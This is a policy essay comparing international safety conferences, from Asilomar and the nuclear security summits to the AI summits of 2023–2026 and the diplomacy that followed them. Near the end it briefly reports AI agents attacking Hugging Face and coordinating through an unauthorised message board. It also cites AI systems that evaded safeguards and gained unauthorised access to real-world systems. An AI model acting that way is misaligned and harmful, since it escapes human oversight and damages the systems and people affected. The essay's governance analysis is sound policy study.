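Participants in the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments had to wait, including copying DNA from highly dangerous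 germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

These terms are unusually precise for a non-binding document, and they had broad support. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records almost unanimous acceptance of the containment principle.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's rules as the model for these guidelines. The NIH's advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, which fits that account. But the NIH had set up the committee in 1974, after Berg's letter asked for one, and a British working party had reported to Parliament on the subject a month before Asilomar, so some rules were coming anyway.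 The conference probably made the rules more detailed, and easier for researchers to accept because their colleagues had voted for them.

Unlike the conference, the NIH could also enforce the guidelines, because researchers who ignored them risked losing their grants. The guidelines remained voluntary for companies, which did not depend on grants.

Few technologies are as easy to restrain as genetic engineering was in 1974. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them relied on public money. The pause also set some of their experiments back by months, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a line of research.

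The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which narrowed a debate about how people should use the technology to one about laboratory safety. Critics have complained about this ever since. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. The 150 people at the meeting probably could not have settled the larger questions in four days, but the public argument came anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined them.

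Berg and colleagues had written that the rules should start strict and change as scientists learned more. The NIH began loosening them in 1979, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than people had feared.

In February 2025 about 300 people, including ethicists, lawyers and security specialists, met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. This time they discussed biological weapons, as well as AI and "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The organisers had clearly taken the old criticism seriously. But the participants produced a collection of separate appeals, which a laboratory would find harder to follow than the four levels of containment recommended in 1975.

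### The human gene-editing summits

By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. Editing an embryo is more controversial than editing cells in a patient because the embryo's descendants can inherit the change. The science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit in Washington that December. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported intensive laboratory research but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

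The statement set no test for either condition and named no body to judge whether anyone had met it. The organising committee alone issued the statement, whereas many of those who voted at Asilomar would have to follow the rules themselves.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. The babies had not been at high risk of catching HIV, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, and the edits could have introduced harmful mutations.

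His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The court also fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Makowski's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. European Scientist's *Chinese scientists who gene edited babies jailed for three years* quotes the court as saying that the three had no licence to practise medicine and had deliberately broken national regulations.

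The reported verdict thus rested on Chinese rules and did not mention the 2015 statement. Making edited babies was not a specific crime in China at the time. Legislators later amended the criminal code, which now covers implanting an edited embryo in a person, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The scandal is a much more obvious cause of that law than the summits are. The Hong Kong meeting probably sped up the reaction, because leading gene-editing researchers and many reporters were already there and could question He Jiankui on stage.

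The 2015 statement may have deterred other scientists, but there is no record of experiments that never happened. However, a determined researcher could use its conditions to argue for going ahead. He Jiankui reportedly also took encouragement from a 2017 report by the American academies, which said that trials might become acceptable under strict conditions.

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position and condemned the experiment. It also said it was time to define a responsible route towards proper trials. Some scientists thought this was the wrong lesson to draw, and researchers elsewhere were calling for a moratorium. The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, were more cautious and said heritable editing was still unacceptable. By then the World Health Organization had convened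 its own expert committee, which published recommendations on governance in 2021. Like the summit organisers, the WHO has no power to stop a clinic.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009 President Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. It was meant to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the part of a bomb that is hardest to make. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. In total, 53 countries took part.

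Each Nuclear Security Summit produced a communiqué that every participating government had to accept. In *Planning for Success at the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* (2011), William Tobey, who had run the American government's main nuclear security programme, called the first one vague and full of escape clauses. After the last summit, his *Descending From the Summit* (2016) reported that American officials had wanted the final communiqué to establish that leaders cannot delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. The text negotiated with other governments read, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

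The hosts got around this problem by asking each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step their own country would take. Chile, for instance, sent about 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the United States. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint promises that other countries didn't have to sign. There were 13 in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. In one of the most important, 35 countries promised in 2014 to write the voluntary security guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into their national rules. China, India and Jordan joined later.

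#### Promises kept, and promises already under way

Sources differ on the number of promises. For the first summit, Tobey gives 54, while Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, give 60. For all four summits, the figures in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) add up to about 350 national promises. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, found more than 935 in leaders' statements and progress reports.

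Governments kept most of their 2010 promises. The Arms Control Association (2012) judged that they had completed about 80 percent by February 2012. Cann and colleagues put the figure above 90 percent by the Seoul summit the following month. Governments had refused to use a common reporting template, but more than 90 percent of participants still published a progress report in 2012 and in 2014. Such reports were rare in this field, where officials often see secrecy as part of security.

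These rates resemble the G7 and G20 scores, and the same doubt applies. Tobey acknowledges that many of the 2010 promises recorded work "already planned or underway". Russia, for example, announced the closure of its last reactor for making weapons-grade plutonium, the end of a long-running effort, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security*. But Tobey thinks the promises often sped up existing work and sometimes started new projects, such as a nuclear security centre in China. Many removals and reactor conversions were waiting only for bureaucratic approval, and a leader who needed something to announce had a reason to grant it.

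#### How much material left

Tobey reports that more than three tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium went into secure storage during the summit years. Cann and colleagues give a lower figure of more than 1.5 tonnes recovered or eliminated by March 2016. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 1,870 tonnes that existed worldwide. Military programmes held 83 percent of that total, while the summits concentrated on civilian material.

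Measuring the removals by tonnage understates their benefit, though. A terrorist group would need only tens of kilograms for a bomb and would probably look for it at a badly guarded research reactor, the kind of site these removals dealt with. The White House counted removals from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries.

The effort to secure nuclear material had started long before 2010. American programmes had moved nearly two tonnes into secure storage by the end of 2008. Ford (2010), in *Controlling Nuclear Materials Worldwide*, complained that the Obama administration was hiding this continuity. By 2010, 77 countries had joined a 2006 initiative against nuclear terrorism, and a Security Council resolution already obliged every state to secure such material. Ford had served under President Bush, who launched the initiative, but the dates support his point about continuity.

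Most of the fall in the number of countries holding weapons-usable nuclear material came before the first nuclear security summit in 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues credit summit promises with speeding up a fall from more than 50 countries to 22, but the higher figure describes an earlier period, so the comparison makes the summits look more effective than they were. Cann and colleagues count 32 such countries in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015.

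#### Ukraine and Belarus

The best evidence that the nuclear security summits made a difference comes from Ukraine. The United States had tried for nearly two decades to remove 234 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Ukraine's research reactors, according to Pomper (2016) in *Nuclear Materials*. American officials then made Ukraine's place at the summits depend on giving it up. Ukraine agreed in 2010, and the last of the uranium left for Russia by the Seoul summit. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and the crisis would probably have been much worse if Ukraine had still held enough uranium for several bombs.

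A deadlock that breaks as soon as someone applies new pressure is about the strongest evidence a case history can offer that the pressure worked. But other explanations are possible. Ukraine had elected a new president two months before the first summit, and the United States offered to pay for a new research facility. The invitation might not have worked without both.

American officials left Belarus out of the first summit because its president refused to give up the country's uranium. Belarus later agreed to give it up, and South Korea said it would invite Belarus to Seoul. But in 2011 Belarus suspended the agreement after the United States imposed sanctions on it, and it still has weapons-usable material. A summit invitation seems to be enough to win over a government that wants better relations with the host, but to have little effect once those relations collapse.

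#### Treaties, guards and incentives

The summits also promoted a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The original treaty covered material in international transit, and the amendment extended it to domestic storage and use. The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, after Nicaragua became the 102nd country to ratify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*.

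The White House counted more than 80 new ratifications since 2009. Cann and colleagues report that 18 summit participants had ratified before the process began and that 26 more did so after the 2010 summit. Since there were only 53 participants, more than half of the 80 must have come from countries that never attended. Summit diplomacy may have influenced some of them too, but the IAEA's members had been holding seminars and discussions on the amendment for years. The United States itself was slow to ratify, and in 2014 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the country had still not ratified two treaties as it had pledged.

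Belgium's experience shows that a crisis can be much more effective than a summit pledge in getting a government to act. Belgium attended all the nuclear security summits, but it placed armed guards at its nuclear facilities only after terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015.

Countries also had less reason to cheat than in most negotiations. Tobey points out that a country that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if nobody else does the same, and loses nothing to its rivals. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma and helps explain why governments kept so many of their promises.

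#### After the last summit

If the nuclear security summits had been driving progress, it should have slowed when they ended, but some of the slowdown began earlier. Between 2009 and 2014, operators converted nine research reactors to safer fuel, compared with 18 in the previous five years. Weeks before the final summit, Obama proposed cutting American spending on international nuclear security by 24 percent. Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country, boycotted that summit.

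Things then got worse. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, wrote in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged. Governments were supposed to keep bringing specific promises to a ministerial meeting at the IAEA in December 2016, but few did.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, regularly scores countries on nuclear security. Neakrase, discussing its 2020 index, reports that protections improved substantially between 2012 and 2018 but much more slowly over the next two years, and suggests that the end of the summits was one reason. In its next index, NTI (2023) found that nuclear security had worsened for the first time.

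The timing fits only loosely, because improvement continued for about two years after the last summit. Governments may have been finishing what they had promised, or the easy work may have run out. There were also other causes by 2023. The NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023) reports worsening risks in 12 of the 22 countries with material, largely because of political instability and crime. Holgate worked for NTI and had a stake in the summits' reputation, but even on a sceptical reading they seem to have been better at producing one-off actions than lasting habits, and the removal of uranium from Ukraine has not been reversed.

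### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) began as a compromise at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many governments wanted to end the United States' special role in overseeing the internet's address system, but the United States refused. Governments instead created a forum where anyone could discuss such questions, with no power to decide them or to supervise the organisations that did.

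Most evaluations of the IGF come from people who run or attend it. In Digital Watch's *Chair's Summary* (2024), the Swiss chair of a review conference credits the UN summit with putting digital issues on the global agenda and the IGF with inspiring many national and regional forums. The second claim is plausible because those forums use the IGF's name and format.

According to Digital Watch's *Knowledge Café* (2025), participants at a July 2025 consultation partly credited the multi-stakeholder approach with connecting billions of people. The number of internet users rose from 972 million in 2005 to 5.4 billion, but cheap mobile phones are a much more likely cause.

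The American government gave up its remaining oversight of the internet's address system in 2016. People had discussed this at the Internet Governance Forum for years, but the government announced the decision nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. His revelations had made its special role much harder to defend. Other organisations negotiated the details, though the forum may have helped by making the eventual arrangement familiar.

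The participants said that companies and governments took too little part, that people from poorer countries struggled with visas and travel costs, and that the discussions had little connection with national policy. One complained of having to read the UN summit's website for an hour to understand how to join in.

They also wanted the UN to stop renewing the forum for fixed periods. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the summit and made the IGF permanent, but gave it no new decision-making powers. The result supports Anthony Downs's idea that institutions survive after public attention has moved on, but the forum's survival is poor evidence that it has improved internet governance. Its lack of power may even explain its survival, because governments have little reason to abolish a forum that can't overrule them.

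### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) nine months before the Bletchley meeting. The summits have since lost the support of both leading AI powers.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
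| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The information about the two powers comes from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singapore institute RSIS. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* instead says China stayed out in 2023, but reports from the time list China among the supporters.

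Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. The number had reached 40 by late February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, France and Ukraine but not India, Israel or Russia.

The countries that did sign the 2026 text agreed to little. It contains 20 principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons and testing systems thoroughly. Countries are to share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition each can interpret as it likes. An expert commission had made five main recommendations the year before, and RSIS finds only two of them in the text. Governments left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a central network of experts.

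In November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul summit text, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in a private meeting that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was no more binding than a summit text, but it involved the two countries that matter most for military AI.

Poor relations between China and the United States partly explain the falling support. RSIS adds that the third summit lost momentum because it was delayed, and that the United States was also quarrelling with Europe, including over Greenland. Before the meeting, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported that the American government would not drive the discussions as it had before.

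The summits' clearest result is at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had launched the summits, sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution called for three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026.

The summits are much harder to connect with changes in what armed forces do. The United States revised its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, three weeks before the meeting in The Hague. The promises it endorsed there added little to what its own rules already required.

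### How the five cases compare

These cases differ in too many ways to establish which feature mattered most. Asilomar and the Nuclear Security Summits have the best records. In both, participants could make precise promises without giving a rival an advantage, and an American agency had money to support or enforce those promises. He Jiankui hoped to gain by acting first, and the major military powers fear falling behind. Neither the gene-editing summits nor the military AI summits offered them anything that would outweigh these motives.

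| Meetings | Number of actors | Precision of promises | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 150 people, mostly biologists | High | NIH guidelines, with grants at stake | The pause held, and national rules followed |
| Gene-editing summits, 2015–2023 | A few science academies, speaking to researchers worldwide | Low | Further summits, a Chinese prosecution and a new law | One scientist is known to have ignored the first statement |
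| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | 53 countries | Low in communiqués, often high in house gifts | Progress reports until 2016 | More than a dozen countries gave up their highly enriched uranium, but progress later slowed |
| Internet Governance Forum, since 2006 | Open to anyone | No promises | Yearly meetings, permanent since 2025 | National forums, with little clear effect on policy |
| Military AI summits, 2023–2026 | 45 to 60 or so endorsing countries | Low | UN resolutions and talks | Both leading powers withdrew their support |

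## The history of the AI summits from 2023 to 2026

In February 2026 the United States and China did not endorse the military AI text at A Coruña, but both endorsed the declaration of the main AI summit in New Delhi that month. They may have stayed with the main series because it is more useful to them, or because it commits them to less. One way to judge is to take the summits in order and check whether elections, accidents or existing plans could also explain what followed each one.

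### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration was the first text on the dangers of frontier AI that the United States and China both endorsed. Inviting China was contentious in Britain, and former prime minister Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak did not withdraw it, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology.

In the year after the summit, Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes, Japan opened one in February 2024, and Singapore and Canada announced their own. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. Two weeks after the summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement.

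Much of this was under way before the summit. The British government had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, about six weeks before it announced the summit, and the institute was essentially that taskforce under a new name. American officials had been working on an executive order since the summer. Biden signed it two days before the summit opened, and the vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced the American institute in London on the first day. The summit probably determined the week of these announcements more than their content. The California meeting between Biden and Xi had a long agenda of its own and would have taken place without Bletchley.

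Japan's institute is better evidence of the summit's influence. The government announced it seven weeks after Bletchley, with the same name and a similar purpose, though Japan may have been copying Britain and the United States rather than responding to the meeting. Only the declaration, the scientific report and the plan to meet again clearly depended on the summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was smaller and more practical. Its main new elements were the company commitments and the plan for a network of safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the ministers' statement. China had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States six months earlier, but this time it sent officials to the ministers' session and did not sign the statement.

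The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Germany and Italy, which had signed the founding text in Seoul, were not among these first members, but Kenya was included without having signed it. The institutes then began running the same tests on the same models to see whether their results matched.

Some cooperation would have developed without the Seoul summit, since the British and American institutes had made their agreement before it. Comparing test methods is also close to a pure coordination game, so the institutes needed little outside pressure to do it. The likely alternative was a handful of bilateral agreements. A shared network is better, especially for smaller countries that nobody would have approached individually.

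After hosting the Seoul summit, South Korea opened a safety institute in November 2024, and its parliament passed a general law on AI that December. Legislators had been working on such a law since before the Bletchley summit, so the law is weak evidence of the Seoul meeting's influence. The institute is somewhat stronger evidence, because the Korean president had promised it at that meeting.

### Paris, February 2025

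France widened the programme and made India co-chair. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government declined to sign for almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. No single change of wording would have won over both, since Vance might have wanted a weaker text and Britain a stronger one.

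The American refusal had an obvious cause in the change of administration. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day. If Kamala Harris had won the election, the United States would probably have signed much the same statement.

Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, was launched at the Paris summit with $400 million in promised funding. Chinese researchers and officials used the summit to present a new association as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. This was useful because foreign institutes had lacked an obvious partner in China.

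Government policy mostly moved the other way, towards growth. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the same week the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Neither decision could have been a response to the summit, because governments do not prepare such changes in a few days. Britain and the Commission, like France as host, had changed direction before it began.

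The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules, criticised the Paris summit in its newsletter *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to speed up AI"). It noted President Macron's promise there that France and Europe would "accelerate", and found no significant progress on coordinating against risks. It also reported a survey in which large majorities across the political spectrum supported compulsory independent audits and incident reports. CeSIA has an interest in such results, but if they are roughly right, French leaders had public support for stricter rules and chose to prioritise other things.

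### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, in India, was the first in a developing country and the largest. Its organisers expected some 250,000 visitors, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. The United States, Britain and China endorsed the declaration.

The return of the United States was a smaller change than it appeared. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the same summit that the American government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still endorse the declaration because the text was entirely voluntary and focused on spreading the technology's benefits. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsers roughly tripled while the texts included less and less about danger. This resembles Harstad's trade-off between broad and deep agreements, but without the main benefit of breadth, because a country that endorses a list of voluntary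 initiatives need not contribute anything.

In its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), CeSIA argues that governments and companies will abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. The title refers to the summit's seven working groups, which India called chakras. CeSIA wants an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to set shared red lines and verify that states respect them. It concedes that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but thinks some inspection methods would carry over.

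Less than ten months have passed since the New Delhi summit, so it is early to judge its results. The most important change since then is that heads of government have begun discussing safety again, at other meetings.

### The scientific report

The scientific report commissioned at the Bletchley summit has continued even though the summits have moved away from their original emphasis on safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. After the first full edition in January 2025, the team published two shorter updates that autumn, because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report. A second edition appeared in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The United States, which had supported the first edition, reportedly declined to back the second.

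The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to support, but its influence is hard to trace. A minister who tightens the rules after reading it may never mention it, and would have heard similar warnings from other scientists.

The United Nations now has its own 40-member scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio is one of the panel's co-chairs. A week before the Bletchley summit, the UN had already appointed the advisory group that later proposed the panel, so the Bletchley report was probably not the reason for creating it. The report more likely gave the panel an experienced co-chair and a tested way of working.

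The panel has also published faster than an annual report would allow. In September 2026 it released a scientific account of that July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, so diplomats had it when the General Assembly opened. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described the agents coordinating through an unauthorised message board.

### The institutes and their network

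The safety institutes have also survived, under new names that reflect changed priorities. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the institutes' network, which Britain coordinates, dropped both "safety" and "institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The changes were partly about presentation, since the American centre still tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the British institute kept most of its technical work. But the new names also reflect a narrower purpose. The British government said its institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and the American centre gained the task of assessing foreign competitors' models.

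Governments were still supporting the partnerships in late 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the British and Canadian institutes would share information on frontier risks, coordinate some evaluations and consider exchanging staff. The institutes' survival fits Anthony Downs's attention cycle. It is also an argument for creating institutions at summits, since an institute, unlike a declaration from 2023, could test a model in 2026.

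However, the network is a modest achievement because it can't require a company to provide a model or act on a bad result. Its value depends on whether governments use its findings, and there is little public evidence on that.

### Evian, Geneva and New York

After February 2026, the main intergovernmental meetings on AI risk took place outside the summit series. AI leaders and governments discussed the subject around the G7 summit at Evian, France, in June. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The General Assembly had created the dialogue in 2025, together with the scientific panel, as a yearly meeting open to every member state. The dialogue deals only with non-military AI and cannot make binding decisions.

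The most demanding text came from Finland and Norway. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
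- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help all regions obtain scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The third demand is the boldest. Such an institution could give governments an agreed threshold at which they would have to meet. No AI summit text had set one, but the call does not propose one either, and the word "explore" commits nobody to building the institution.

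The original list of signatories included none of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit, nor Switzerland, the next host, but it did include the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made France's absence its headline. France may have found it awkward to sign two days before it chaired the Security Council meeting on the same subject, or its government may have disliked the text. The United States and China were also absent. Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa signed, but few of the 20 signatories have a company that builds frontier models, so they were mostly demanding restraint from companies based elsewhere.

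The invited speakers at the Security Council meeting on 23 September included representatives of some of those companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to verify one another's promises.

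Clément Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked. He wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do, but worried that frightening stories would drive policy and concentrate AI in a few companies and countries. The speakers agreed most clearly on reporting incidents. They disagreed about openness. Delangue saw widely available models as a defence, but a government trying to control dangerous models would find widely available ones harder to recall.

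The meeting was a briefing, at which the Council hears speakers and does not normally adopt anything. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China responded from opposite positions. Kratsios restated the American objection to global governance. China has favoured new international institutions for AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. American companies could gain from rules that also applied to their Chinese competitors, even if, as critics might say, China wants to shape such a body.

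### The Paris Call

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November with a meeting at the Élysée Palace, held mostly by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together, whereas they had signed separate texts at the main AI summits.

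The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The newer list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments and nine companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
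- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Canadian copy also leaves "verification" out of the areas that need urgent results, while the Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut them down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories promised to share information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism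 would help" them do so.

The Paris Call improves on the Seoul commitments by explicitly covering internal use, but it is weaker in other ways. The Seoul text tied stopping to a risk threshold, whereas in Paris companies promised to have a way to stop a model without saying when they would use it. The Paris text calls for independent evaluation only "where appropriate". Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits and reports CeSIA's objection that it lacks teeth. The objection is fair, because a company could satisfy most of the text with procedures it already has, and without deadlines nobody could say when it had failed.

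Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Only five of the nine companies that signed had also signed at Seoul, so fifteen of the twenty Seoul signatories were missing. At the end of September, Google and Meta had, however, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in an agreement with the White House to police their own models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes that agreement as "moral". The Paris Call asks companies to follow standards under the oversight of national authorities, which may help explain why some preferred the White House agreement.

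| Text in autumn 2026 | United States | China | Google and Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | No | No | For governments only | For governments only |
| US–China incident channel, 26 September | Yes | Yes | For governments only | For governments only |
| White House agreement, late September | Host | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | No | No | Yes |

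### The United States and China

The United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, have mostly dealt with each other directly. At the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Both governments confirmed the channel in statements on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account gave few details, but added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Much of the White House statement was about trade, including coal and rare earths.

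Setting up an incident channel is a coordination problem, since both governments would rather know whether an attack came from a runaway agent or a hostile government. Neither has to slow its AI industry to use the channel, so it is easier to agree on than limits on AI, and both have reason to keep it working. But either government could stop answering during a crisis, when both would need the channel most.

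The leaders of the two countries met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and reports from there mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI. That phrase could mean a ban on AI-designed weapons or little more than a promise to keep talking. It would matter a great deal if the two countries specified a test that each could use to check the other's compliance.

The United States objects to a worldwide system that could constrain it but accepts bargains with a rival and voluntary promises by its own companies, so its position is more consistent than it may appear. The AI summits fit neither of these accepted categories well. They may still have helped the two countries' officials get to know one another, though the leaders could put AI on the agenda of their own meetings without the summits in Bletchley or New Delhi.

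### The G20 and Britain's proposed compact

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States is the host, so the leaders are unlikely to endorse anything resembling global governance of AI.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and has different plans. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

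The plan could delay action in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, even though members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight. This order is defensible because a British law alone would have limited effect on American and Chinese developers. But the G20 includes the United States, which could block a strong compact. Britain might then spend a year negotiating a voluntary text and have neither a global agreement nor a law.

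### Did summits or incidents bring safety back?

The timing suggests that incidents do more than regular summits to put AI safety on the diplomatic agenda. Governments held AI summits in 2025 and 2026, but safety became less prominent at both, so regular summits were not enough to keep it on the agenda. It returned to the centre of diplomacy within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face. Even the original Bletchley summit followed a shock from outside diplomacy, the release of ChatGPT.

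The Call for Control also suggests that recent incidents, rather than the summits, prompted leaders to act. It cites AI systems that evaded safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and it doesn't mention any of the AI summits. Leaders could have cited these incidents to justify something they already wanted, but several of their governments had endorsed the much milder New Delhi declaration only seven months earlier.

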